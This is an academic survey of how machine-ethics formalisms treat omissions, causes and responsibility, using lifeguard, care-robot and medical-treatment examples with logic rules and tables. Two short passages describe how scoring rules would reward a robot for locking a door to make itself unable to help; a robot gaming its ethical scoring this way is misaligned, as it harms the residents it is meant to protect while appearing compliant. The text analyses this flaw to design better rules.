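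An availability condition excludes people who could not have watered the flowers, but it still includes people whom nobody expected to water them. Twenty people may have been at home with a hose when only one had promised to help. The condition also excludes fewer people when more time is allowed. Over a fortnight the king could have flown in, so Zimmerman's definition, which covers omissions of actions far in the future, would include his omission. A formalism without this condition includes everyone who did not water the flowers. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) writes the omission of action $b$ by agent $a$ as $\neg Does(a,b)$, so the king omits to water the flowers wherever he is. Its definition of causal laws also lets omissions be causes, which it acknowledges is controversial.

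Norms can shorten the list much further if an absence counts as a cause only when it is abnormal, for example because someone broke a promise or neglected a job. That leaves the neighbour who promised. Vaassen argues that two influential versions of this approach fail for double prevention, in which one event removes something that would have blocked another. In some guns, pulling the trigger removes a catch that holds back a spring. The absence of the catch helps to cause the shot, but it is not abnormal, because the gun is supposed to work that way.

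Norms are also a problem for a program that separates facts from ethics. If it relies on the lifeguard's duty to establish that she caused the death, it has made part of the moral judgement before its ethical layer begins. Sarmiento and colleagues follow the legal scholar Richard Wright, who holds that inquiring into causes should be factual and independent of policy choices. By that standard, all twenty neighbours should stay on the list of causes, and the promise should matter only when the program assigns blame. This seems the better design, although the program will then use "cause" much more broadly than most people do.

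### Four causal relations

Berreby and colleagues let omissions have consequences in their 2018 model. The model distinguishes four relations, depending on whether a later event happens and whether that event is automatic or somebody's choice.

| Relation | What the earlier event does | An example that starts with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| causes | makes true a precondition of an automatic event, which happens | a lifeguard does not pull a swimmer out, and he drowns |
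| enables | makes true a precondition of someone's action or omission, which happens | a resident does not shut the door, and a burglar walks in |
| prevents | makes false a precondition of an automatic event, which does not happen | a cook does not light the oven, and the bread does not bake |
| excludes | makes false a precondition of an action, which never becomes available | a host does not unlock the gate, and a guest cannot come in |

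Berreby and colleagues separate causing from enabling because people cannot be fully responsible for one another's choices. In their example, John reveals Sam's whereabouts to Pat, who then attacks Sam. John only enables the attack, while Pat causes the harm. Some legal philosophers hold that an accomplice also causes the harm. A programmer who shares their view can add a rule that extends causation through enabled actions.

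In the lifeguard's case, the causal chain depends on the reversed effects that the model gives to omissions. A rescue would make "the swimmer is in trouble" false, so omitting the rescue has the effect of making it true:

$$\text{omit rescue (step 1)} \rightarrow \text{in trouble (step 2)} \rightarrow \text{drowning (step 2)}$$

The rule for causes requires the omission to have the fluent as an effect and the fluent to be true at the next step. It does not require the fluent to have been false before, so the omission counts as a cause of the swimmer's being in trouble at step 2, even though he was already in trouble at step 1.

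### Testing one failed rescue

Once the program has found a causal link, it compares what happened with alternative scenarios. For the lifeguard, the four tests amount to these questions:

- **Simple counterfactual dependence:** If she had gone in and other people's actions had stayed the same, would the swimmer have lived?
- **Cruciality:** If she had gone in, would he have lived whatever anyone did from then on?
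- **Extrinsic necessity:** If she had gone in, would he have died whatever anyone did from then on?
- **Elicited necessity:** Once she had stayed in her chair, was his death inevitable whatever anyone did next?

The answers depend on what else could have happened on the beach. In every row below, the lifeguard stays seated, nobody else helps, and the swimmer dies.

| Situation | Dependence | Cruciality | Extrinsic necessity | Elicited necessity |
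|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is near | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A surfer could still have saved him one step later | yes | yes | no | no |
| After a rescue, he would have needed resuscitation | no | no | no | yes |
| He had already swallowed a fatal poison | no | no | yes | yes |

According to Berreby and colleagues, extrinsic necessity tends to reduce responsibility, and the other three properties tend to increase it. They also express Lorini, Longin and Mayor's concept of active responsibility as elicited necessity without extrinsic necessity. The lifeguard meets this condition in the first and third rows. In the second, she doesn't meet it because the surfer is present, even though the surfer did nothing.

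The resuscitation case exposes a weakness in the test for simple dependence. In the alternative scenario, the lifeguard brings the swimmer ashore, but he dies because the program leaves newly available actions, such as resuscitation, unperformed. By this test, his death does not depend on her omission, although a competent rescue would have saved him. The test for extrinsic necessity avoids this mistake because it includes the scenario in which someone resuscitates him.

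### Presence and absence as values of a variable

Structural equations, the most common formalism for causes of particular events, need no special rules for omissions. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes the dead flowers with three variables. $H$ is 1 if the weather is hot, $W$ is 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and $D$ is 1 if they die. We can write the relationship as

$$D = H \wedge \neg W$$

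In the actual case, $H=1$, $W=0$ and $D=1$. If we set $W$ to 1 and leave $H$ unchanged, $D$ becomes 0, so $W=0$ passes the simple test for a cause. The values 0 and 1 are only labels, so a modeller could equally use 1 for "fails to water". *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) uses that convention for fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine. It assigns 1 to the public's failure to raise an alert and shows that this failure was an actual cause of a lock failure.

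That result uses the definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which has three conditions. The cause and the effect must both have occurred, the effect must depend on the cause when we hold certain other variables fixed, and the cause must contain no unnecessary parts. Holding variables fixed is useful when there is a backup. For Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, Bourgne gives these equations:

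$$SH = ST \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH \qquad BS = SH \vee BH$$

$ST$ and $BT$ are Suzy's and Billy's throws, $SH$ and $BH$ are their hits, and $BS$ is the bottle shattering. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle, so the shattering does not simply depend on her throw. The definition holds $BH$ at 0, its actual value, and then removes her throw. The bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. But Billy's rock has to miss for no reason, which Bourgne calls a "miracle". Billy's backup throw matters only because the definition holds an absence fixed, his not hitting the bottle, when the equations would have him hit it.

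Structural equations do not solve the problem of too many causes, because every neighbour can have a variable. *Graded Causation and Defaults* addresses it by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. For $W=0$ to be a cause, the world in which the neighbour waters the flowers must not be less normal than the actual one. Someone who always ranks inaction as more normal than action will never count an omission as a cause. Someone who ranks them equally will accept omissions freely, and someone who ranks kept promises above broken ones will pick out the omission of the neighbour who promised. All three can agree on the equations and differ only on the ranking. This would suit a layered reasoner quite well, since the ranking could be a separate, visible input.

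The ranking also has to account for whether the agent was available. If the neighbour was also out of town, there was no reason to expect watering, and the omission does not count as a cause. An action language can derive this from a precondition, but in structural equations the modeller has to specify it. Inaction can also be hard to identify. *Graded Causation and Defaults* discusses whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath does so by an omission.

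### The NESS test

Wright's test for causes in tort law is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition caused a consequence if it was a necessary element of some set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the consequence. The test is close to Mackie's account and handles backups without miracles. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of two factories, one making speakers and the other medicines, that start production at the same moment. Either factory's waste is enough to cut off a village's drinking water. The village would still have lost its water if only one factory had operated, so neither counts as a cause under a test of simple dependence. Both count under the NESS test, because each is a necessary element of a sufficient set.

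*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* objects that the test never defines "sufficient". It mentions a poison whose antidote works if given within five minutes. The poison is sufficient for death only if nobody gives the antidote in time, so even an ordinary poisoning seems to need an absence in its sufficient set.

Sarmiento and colleagues make the test precise by applying it to a trace. They start with a smallest set of facts that made the consequence true, where a fact can be a fluent or its negation. For each fact, they look for the event that made it true. If that event was automatic, they repeat the search for its own trigger, and they stop when they reach an action. An event $e$ at time $t$ is a direct cause of a fact $l$ at a later time $t_l$ if it meets three conditions:

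- $l$ was false in the state $S_t$.
- $e$ was enough to make $l$ true in the next state.
- $l$ remained true until $t_l$.

An omission cannot be a cause on this definition, because causes must be events in the trace and the language's only events are actions and automatic events. Adding omissions as events with reversed effects would not help. The swimmer was already in trouble when the lifeguard did not rescue him, so her omission does not meet the condition that $l$ was false. The same omission counts as a cause in the 2018 model only because that model's rule lacks this condition.

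Absences can still appear in the causal history as false fluents. Suppose the swimmer drowns if he is in trouble and nobody is holding him. A wave at time 0 puts him in trouble, so the wave is a cause of the drowning. If nobody was holding him when the story began, the program traces that fact to an artificial event at time −1, which stands for everything that happened earlier, and the lifeguard does not appear in the history. If a surfer was holding him at time 0 and let go, letting go made "nobody is holding him" true, so it is also a cause.

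So the definition counts removing a barrier as a cause, but not failing to provide one. Under it, a doctor causes a patient's death by unplugging a respirator but not by never plugging it in. That may be acceptable, but the result is harder to accept when a man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest and stays there until she suffocates. If he was already there at the start, the program traces the weight on her chest to the artificial event and does not count his staying there as causing anything.

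A programmer could make the omission qualify as a cause by inventing a fluent, "the lifeguard has missed her chance", that the omission makes true, and adding it to the conditions for drowning. But then a swimmer on a beach without lifeguards could never drown in the model unless the programmer added that case too. The description of drowning would also already contain the answer to whether the lifeguard's omission was a cause.

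Sarmiento and colleagues write that an agent's failure to avert a harm is relevant to the ethical evaluation, and they plan to add a relation for prevention like the one in the 2018 model. They expect this to be hard in structural equations, which do not distinguish making a fluent false from making an event not occur.

### Two lifeguards who stay seated

Suppose two lifeguards, Lucy and Max, both stay seated while a swimmer drowns, and either could have saved the swimmer alone. Under the formal definition that Sarmiento and colleagues gave in 2025, two events overdetermine an outcome if it happens when both occur, would still happen if only one of them occurred, and would not happen if neither did. The two omissions do not overdetermine the death, because the swimmer would have lived if only one lifeguard had stayed seated. The table applies the definition to this case and to a different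 rescue that needs two people to row a boat.

| Who stays seated | Either could save him alone | The rescue needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy and Max | he drowns | he drowns |
| only Lucy | he lives | he drowns |
| only Max | he lives | he drowns |
| neither | he lives | he lives |
| Overdetermined? | no | yes |

If either lifeguard, Lucy or Max, could have saved the victim alone, the drowning required both omissions, so it depended on each, and neither lifeguard can say that he would have died anyway. If the rescue needed both of them, each can say this, because the other's omission was enough for him to drown. Two omissions therefore overdetermine a death when neither rescuer could have prevented it alone, unlike two assassins' shots, which do so when either is enough to kill.

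The 2018 test for cruciality gives the same results as the middle column. Each omission is crucial, because the swimmer lives in every scenario in which that lifeguard goes in. This does not fit Berreby and colleagues' illustration, in which a man has started using drugs. They call the case crucial if his doctor was the only person who could have noticed, but not if any of his relatives could have. By their formal definition, each relative's failure to step in is crucial too. The illustration seems to be about how many people had the power to help. Their printed program also gives the wrong result when the rescue needs both lifeguards. It reverses all the omissions at a time step together, so Lucy and Max both go out in the boat, and the program's output is that the death depended on each omission separately.

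The 2025 typology divides overdetermination into several kinds, according to how the two causal paths interact and when they end. If the swimmer drowns because of a single fact, such as the boat still being on the beach, then two simultaneous refusals to row are a "symmetric" case. If each empty seat is a separate condition for drowning, they are a "synchronous duplicative" case. The events are the same in both cases, which differ only in the programmer's choice of fluents. These labels also presuppose that omissions can be causes, which the group's own NESS definition does not allow.

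An American court case has the same structure, but with a delay between the two failures. A rental company never inspected a car's defective brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without ever pressing them. Pressing the pedal would not have stopped the car, and an inspection would not have made the driver press it. If the two failures count as separate conditions for the collision, this would be an "asynchronous duplicative" case. The list of actions matters here as well, because the driver omitted to press the pedal but never had the option of stopping the car with it.

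Strictly, the 2025 definition does not yet cover omissions. It tests an event by deleting it and leaving every other event in that step unchanged. But if an agent must either perform or omit each available action, deleting an omission means adding the action. Sarmiento and colleagues give the similar example of someone who must turn left if they cannot turn right, and leave such cases aside. Extending the definition is fairly easy for a chosen omission, because the missing action is compatible with everything else the agent did. A forced omission is harder because the missing action conflicts with something else the agent did. If Lucy stayed where she was because she was holding on to a toddler at the water's edge, the alternative scenario has to specify how they let go of each other, and there may be another death to explain.

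### Causes when several agents act at once

The situation calculus is a logic that represents each situation by the actions that led to it. Most definitions of cause in this logic assume that actions happen one after another. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) still attributes this assumption to the two definitions it builds on. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2025) allow simultaneous moves in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*. They believe theirs is the first action-based account to do so for several agents, although Sarmiento and colleagues had already handled two factories starting up at once.

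In Karimian and colleagues' framework, every agent selects one move at each time step, and a joint action called a "tick" carries out all the moves at once. To find out whose moves mattered, they replace moves with "wait", which has no effects, and look for the smallest set of moves that would still have produced the outcome. In their version of the bottle story, Billy's rock is large enough to break the bottle in one throw, while Suzy needs two. His throw and her second throw land in the same step. This gives two separate causal chains, one with only Suzy's moves and the other with only Billy's. Similarly, if a candidate needs six votes and gets seven, any six of them form a cause.

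This method removes both Lucy and Max, because staying seated has the same result as "wait", so the smallest sufficient set contains no real moves. The cause of the drowning is then a tick in which everybody waits. This could be read as a joint omission, but the method would give the same result if both lifeguards had been miles away. The framework specifies which moves are legal for each agent, so a programmer could add a check that a rescue was available.

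In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) turn a causal model based on structural equations into a game in which each transition sets the agents' variables to particular values. They use Halpern and Pearl's framework to work out the effects. Setting Lucy's variable to "stays seated" and setting it to "goes in" are both moves, so the notation allows her omission to be a cause.

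The care robot can do two things at once, so a model of it needs more than simultaneous agents. In the framework of Karimian and colleagues, the robot would have one move per step, so "steady Ann and press the alarm" would have to be a single move, and "wait" would replace both actions together. A programmer could list the robot's two arms as separate agents to find out which one made the difference.

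## How ethical rules judge omissions

The ethical rule in the reasoner's top layer determines whether Ben's fall counts against the care robot. The lower layers first establish what the robot did and omitted, and which events caused which others. The rule then combines these facts with values or duties that a programmer has entered, and returns the options it permits.

In their 2017 program, Berreby and colleagues distinguish rules that compare an action with its alternatives from rules that judge each action on its own. Comparative rules take account of help the agent could have given, because another option includes that help. The other rules do so only if the omission has its own entry.

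### Act utilitarianism

Act utilitarianism permits an action only if no alternative has better consequences overall. Berreby and colleagues write the central rule in one line:

```
imp(actUti,A1) :- weightAct(A1,N1), weightAct(A2,N2), N1<N2.
```

`weightAct` adds up the weights of everything an action causes, with positive weights for good consequences and negative weights for bad ones. An action is impermissible (`imp`) if another action has a higher total, and permissible otherwise.

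In one example, a doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The rule permits only Gamma, which has the largest surplus of cures over deaths.

This rule assumes that each simulation contains one action. Suppose a fall counts as 10 units of harm and an unpressed alarm as 4, so steadying Ann is worth 10 and pressing the alarm is worth 4. The rule then forbids pressing the alarm, because steadying Ann has a higher total, even if the robot is already steadying Ann and has an arm free. The version Bourgne presents for the ACE framework also compares actions one by one, although that framework allows simultaneous actions.

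The solution is to compare whole sets of actions. Answer set programming has a statement for this:

```
#minimize { C,X : cost(X,C), undone(X) }.
```

Here `undone(X)` means that task `X` remains undone, and `C` is the resulting loss. The solver keeps only the scenarios with the lowest total loss. This version doesn't need to represent omissions separately. A forced omission adds as much loss as a chosen one, but a task that nobody could have done adds the same amount to every scenario, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The program does need to represent concurrency, because it must specify which tasks the robot can combine.

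### Prohibitions

Berreby and colleagues write a prohibition on killing as follows:

```
imp(conduct,A) :- act(A), cons(S,A,T,kill(N,G)).
```

`cons` means that action `A`, performed at time `T` in simulation `S`, leads to the killing of `N` people in group `G`. All three treatments kill someone, so the rule forbids all three. To obey it, the doctor would have to treat nobody, but the example doesn't simulate that option, so the program never evaluates it.

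The condition `act(A)` limits the rule to actions. A similar rule against causing falls would permit the robot to let Ben fall, whether its other arm was busy or idle.

A programmer could extend the prohibition to omissions, since omissions can be causes in the 2018 model. It would then matter whether an omission was forced. If a third resident, Carl, also lost his balance, a robot with two arms would break the extended rule whatever it did. Exempting forced omissions would solve this, but it would also allow the robot to let anyone fall whenever both its arms were busy.

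### A duty to rescue

The rule based on Asimov's First Law that Lindner and colleagues use for action plans is close to a duty to rescue. If $\text{end}(\pi)$ is the final state of a plan $\pi$, the rule is

$$\text{permitted}(\pi) \iff \text{for every harm } h \text{ in } \text{end}(\pi),\; h \text{ is in } \text{end}(\pi') \text{ for every plan } \pi'$$

The rule permits a plan that ends in a harm only if every other plan ends in that harm too. It compares plans, so it can be applied without identifying omissions or determining whether they are forced. But it applies to each harm separately. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are all off balance, and the robot can prevent any one of the falls but not all three. Every plan then allows a fall that another plan would prevent, so the rule permits no plan.

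An alternative is to write the duty in terms of chosen omissions. None of these systems has such a rule, but the test for chosen omissions makes it easy to construct:

```
imp(rescue,T) :- task_chosen(X,T), urgent(X).
```

This rule forbids any time step in which the robot leaves out an urgent task that it could have added. At least one option is always permissible, because the robot can keep adding tasks until no more fit. Whether a time step is permissible now depends only on whether its omissions are forced or chosen.

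### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. Lindner and colleagues give it five conditions:

- The action is good or neutral in itself.
- The agent intends some good consequence.
- The agent intends no bad consequence.
- No bad consequence is a means to the agent's goal.
- The good consequences sufficiently outweigh the bad ones.

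Berreby and colleagues reduce these to three rules, which look like this in simplified form:

```
forbidden(A) :- bad(A).
forbidden(A) :- causes(A,Harm), causes(Harm,Benefit),
                bad(Harm), good(Benefit).
forbidden(A) :- more_harm_than_good(A).
```

The first rule of the doctrine of double effect forbids actions that are bad in themselves. The second forbids actions whose bad effects lead to good ones. It also covers intention, on the assumption that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it. The third forbids actions that do more harm than good. In the printed program, this rule would never apply because it refers to the test comparing benefits and harms by the wrong name. Of the three treatments, the doctrine permits only Beta. Alpha kills more patients than it cures, and 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the 30 patients who die.

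Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent intentions directly and add the condition that the agent would rather not have had to perform the harmful action. They leave it out of their formal version because it is difficult to reason about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances.

All these versions start from an action, so none has to deal with omissions. Extending the doctrine to omissions raises the problem of which benefits to count. If the robot leaves an arm idle and Ben falls, its omission has a bad effect and no good one, so it fails the last condition. If the robot uses one arm to steady Ann and the other to press the alarm, it is unclear how much benefit to weigh against Ben's fall. The two tasks together are worth 14, which outweighs a fall, but pressing the alarm is worth only 4, which does not. Either arm could have held Ben, so the facts don't determine which task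 took the arm he needed.

### The care robot's seven options

The rules give these verdicts under the costs above when Ann, Ben and the alarm are all within reach. The duty to rescue is the Asimov rule, except that it counts only falls as harms.

| What the robot does | Loss | Utilitarianism | Prohibition on causing falls | Duty to rescue | Rule against chosen omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
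| Nothing | 24 | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Presses the alarm only | 20 | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Steadies one person only | 14 | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Steadies one person and presses the alarm | 10 | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Steadies both people | 4 | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |

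The second-last row covers two of the three pairs of tasks. The rule against chosen omissions permits all three pairs, because a robot with both arms in use has no chosen omissions. It therefore permits the robot to press the alarm and let Ben fall, although steadying him instead would have cut the loss from 10 to 4. If "wave" were on the list of actions, the rule would even permit the robot to wave both arms while everyone fell.

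HERA's Pareto principle also permits exactly the three pairs. But it would forbid waving, and it does not require a record of omissions. A program can rule out the two worse pairs only by comparing whole sets of tasks, using information about how much each task matters.

The distinction between forced and chosen omissions is more useful for explaining a bad verdict than for reaching a verdict. If Ben fell while one of the robot's arms was idle, engineers should find out why the robot did not use that arm. If the robot was pressing the alarm at the time, they should look at how it ranks its tasks.

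### Counting the same fall twice

A program that represents omissions can count them twice if it adds the benefits of what the robot did and subtracts the harms of what it omitted. Under this rule, steadying both people scores $10 + 10 - 4 = 16$, while steadying one and pressing the alarm scores $10 + 4 - 10 = 4$. The scores differ by 12, but the outcomes differ by only 6, because Ben's fall counts both as a missing benefit and as a harm, and so does the unpressed alarm.

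In general, if the tasks the robot performs are worth $v$ out of a possible 24, the score is

$$v - (24 - v) = 2v - 24$$

Doubling every value doesn't change the order of the options, so it does no harm in HERA's trolley problem, which scores both deaths and survivals. The order can change when the program doubles some values but counts others only once. Suppose the robot can steady both people only by dropping a piece of equipment, a loss of 8. The real losses are 12 for steadying both and 10 for steadying one and pressing the alarm, so the second option is better. But the scores are now 8 and 4, so the program ranks the first higher.

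Double counting also rewards a robot for making itself unable to help. If Ben is behind a locked door, not steadying him is no longer an omission, so steadying Ann and pressing the alarm scores 14 instead of 4. A robot could gain 10 points by locking the door, although Ben would fall either way.

Even without omissions, the choice of which events count as good can have a large effect. Berreby and colleagues also run their medical example with a theory of rights, which counts any event as good if it involves people and doesn't violate their right to life. The 65 patients on whom Alpha has no effect therefore count in its favor. Alpha scores 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40, so act utilitarianism permits only Alpha, the treatment that cures the fewest patients.

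It would be safer to give each outcome one value and use the record of omissions only to explain how the outcome came about. This is especially important in the 2018 model, where a program that scored the reversed effects alongside the effects of actions would count everything twice.

### Weighing harm done above harm allowed

None of these systems gives harm done a greater weight than harm allowed, but it is not hard to construct a rule that does. Let $D(X)$ be the total harm that the robot's actions cause under option $X$, and let $L(X)$ be all other harm. The program would choose the option with the lowest value of

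$$\text{cost}(X) = w \cdot D(X) + L(X), \qquad w > 1$$

Suppose the robot can reach Ben only by pushing past a visitor, whose bruises carry a penalty of 3. Steadying both residents then has a total penalty of $3w + 4$, including the penalty for not pressing the alarm. Steadying Ann and pressing the alarm has a total penalty of 10. The robot should push past the visitor if $w$ is less than 2 and let Ben fall if $w$ is greater than 2. Setting $w$ is a moral decision, so it belongs in the ethical layer.

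A stricter version would give absolute priority to harm done. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) rank values in levels and compare plans at the first level where they differ. Their example is a hospital robot that is delivering blood and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. Avoiding danger ranks above avoiding annoyance. The robot's goal of arriving without delay normally ranks last, but it can rank above avoiding annoyance when the delivery is urgent. The robot then sounds the horn, except near the theatre.

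The care robot could have "never injure anyone" at the first level, "nobody falls" at the second and "the alarm is pressed" at the third. This ordering seems too strict, because the robot would let Ben fall to spare the visitor a bruise.

Neither version needs to identify omissions, because harm that the robot could not have prevented appears in $L(X)$ for every option and cancels out. But both need a causal layer that can identify harm done, and the group's definition of causes would misclassify cases such as that of the man who stays sitting on a woman's chest.

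Giving forced omissions a lower weight than chosen ones would be a mistake if the robot used the weights to plan, though it might seem fair. If forced omissions carried half the penalty, a robot that waved both arms and helped nobody would have a total penalty of 12, while one that steadied Ann and left its other arm idle would have 14. The program would therefore choose waving.

### Why plans are harder to judge

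These verdicts cover a single time step, and a longer plan can reverse them. Suppose the alarm calls a nurse who arrives one time step later, and Ben takes two time steps to fall. If the robot steadies Ann and presses the alarm, the nurse catches Ben, and the loss is zero. The robot is still forced to omit steadying Ben at the first step, but the omission now does no harm. A robot that minimised the loss one step at a time would miss this plan.

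A programmer must also choose which moments of a plan to evaluate. Lindner and colleagues give a plan the value of its final state, so a plan in which Ben falls at step 2 and the robot lifts him at step 4 scores the same as one in which he never falls. They suggest recording harm with facts that become true when it happens and stay true. Grandi and colleagues use a logic with operators for "always" and "eventually", so a programmer can state directly that Ben should never fall.

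The number of plans grows quickly too. With seven options at every step, there are more than 282 million plans of ten steps. Checking even one plan can be hard because the program must work out what would have happened without parts of it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a room lit by both a lamp and a candle. Removing either light leaves an object in the room visible, so a program that removed only one at a time would wrongly report that neither mattered. It has to remove both together. For a plan with ten actions, there are 1,023 ways to leave out one or more of them.

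They prove how hard it is to check a plan under each rule:

| Rule | Difficulty of checking one plan |
|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov rule | PSPACE-complete |

For the co-NP-complete rules, a violation is easy to confirm once found, but finding it may require searching many combinations. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. Here the program may have to search all possible plans for a better one, including plans that share no actions with the one it is checking. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either class.

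Comparing two given plans is much easier, and Grandi and colleagues show that it takes only polynomial time in their framework. A robot could therefore quickly answer a question such as "Why didn't you steady Ben first?" by comparing its plan with that alternative, but establishing that no better plan existed would be much harder.

### Five principles for whole plans

Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024), use the situation calculus and treat an ethical principle as a filter that takes a set of plans and returns the permissible ones. Their five principles permit a plan under these conditions:

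- **Utilitarianism:** no other plan ends in a better state.
- **Hedonism:** the plan ends in a better state than the one it started from.
- **No New Harm:** the plan ends in no harm that was absent at the start, unless every plan does.
- **Remove Harm:** the plan ends in no harm that was present at the start, unless every plan does.
- **Harm Avoidance:** the plan ends in no harm that some other plan would have avoided.

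In one example, a robot in a burning building can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department, but only one at a time. The employees will be injured unless it evacuates them first, and the building is already being damaged. If injury and damage both count as harm, No New Harm requires the robot to evacuate the employees first, while Remove Harm requires it to extinguish the fire first. Harm Avoidance combines the two rules, so it permits none of the robot's options.

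Limarga and colleagues intend No New Harm to cover harm for which an agent is actively responsible, and they illustrate Remove Harm with someone who does not help a drowning child. But the principles depend on when the harm began, not on who caused it. If the robot fails to evacuate an employee, the employee suffers a new injury, so No New Harm forbids the plan even though the fire caused the injury. It would also forbid letting Ben fall, because he was still standing at the start.

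Hedonism has a different problem with prevention. Nobody in the building is injured at the start, so a robot whose only value is safety cannot improve on that state, and the principle permits no plan. Comparing each plan's outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing would make the evacuation count as an improvement.

Limarga and colleagues then test the principles against 15 properties, seven of which they adapt from the theory of voting and collective choice:

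| Property | Meaning | Principles that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential Equivalence | plans with the same final state get the same verdict | all five |
| Maximal Welfare | no available plan is better than a permitted one | Utilitarianism |
| Aggregationism | a plan at least as good as a permitted one is also permitted | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |
| Independence | a plan's verdict does not depend on the alternatives | Hedonism |
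| Beneficence | permitted plans improve on the starting state | Hedonism |
| Positive Responsibility | plans that make the same new facts true get the same verdict | No New Harm |
| Negative Responsibility | plans that keep the same old facts true get the same verdict | Remove Harm |
| Harmlessness | a plan with no harms beyond those of a permitted plan is also permitted | No New Harm, Remove Harm, Harm Avoidance |
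| Consistency Preservation | at least one plan is permitted if any are available | Utilitarianism |
| Iteration | applying the principle again to the permitted plans changes nothing | all five |
| Cut | removing only forbidden plans leaves the permitted ones permitted | all five |
| Aizerman | removing only forbidden plans makes no other plan permitted | Utilitarianism, Hedonism |
| Chernoff | a permitted plan stays permitted when other plans are removed | all five |
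| Sen | if two sets of plans share a permitted plan, anything permitted in their overlap is permitted in both | all five |
| Arrow | if plans are removed but a permitted one is left, the verdicts on the rest stay the same | all five |

Consequential Equivalence matters most for omissions. If the robot pushes Ben over in one plan and lets him fall in another, and the final states are the same, all five principles must give both plans the same verdict. They must also judge forced and chosen omissions alike when the final states are the same. A programmer could avoid this by adding a fluent such as "the robot pushed Ben", but the principle would then depend on a record of how the harm happened.

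The three harm-based principles also lack the Aizerman property, which gives a robot another incentive to disable itself. Suppose Ann's fall, Ben's fall and the unpressed alarm all count as harms. Harm Avoidance then forbids all three pairs of tasks, because each leaves a harm that another pair would prevent. If the robot locks Ben's door, his fall becomes unavoidable, and steadying Ann while pressing the alarm becomes permissible. A program could prevent this by starting its evaluation before the robot locks the door.

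### Tests on a handful of cases

Researchers have tested these rules on very few cases. Berreby and colleagues applied their 2017 program to the three medical treatments, Lindner and colleagues applied theirs to two trolley problems, and Limarga and colleagues used the fire example. Grandi and colleagues used only the blood delivery example and left implementation in robots for future work. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two of the 19 trolley problems from an earlier psychological experiment, and each simulation took about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. These examples can show that a rule gives the expected answer in a familiar case, and the proofs establish what follows from its definition, but neither can show that the rule would work in a real care home.

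Zhong and colleagues report that nearly half of the papers they examined that start from explicit principles contain no evaluation, and that the field has no standard way to compare systems. They also describe physical trials of Asimov's inaction clause. Alan Winfield and other researchers had a small robot try to keep other robots, standing in for humans, from reaching a virtual hole. One set of trials used a single "human" and another used two, so that the robot might be unable to protect both.

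Louise Dennis and others later used a program to check every possible run of a model of this robot. One property they verified was the duty to rescue for a single harm. The robot chose an action that it expected to end with a human in the hole only if it expected the same result from every other action.

The agents in the formal examples all perform one action at a time, so these examples could not show whether a rule handles forced and chosen omissions correctly. A better test would keep Ben's fall the same and vary whether the robot's other arm was holding Ann, pressing the alarm, waving or hanging idle.
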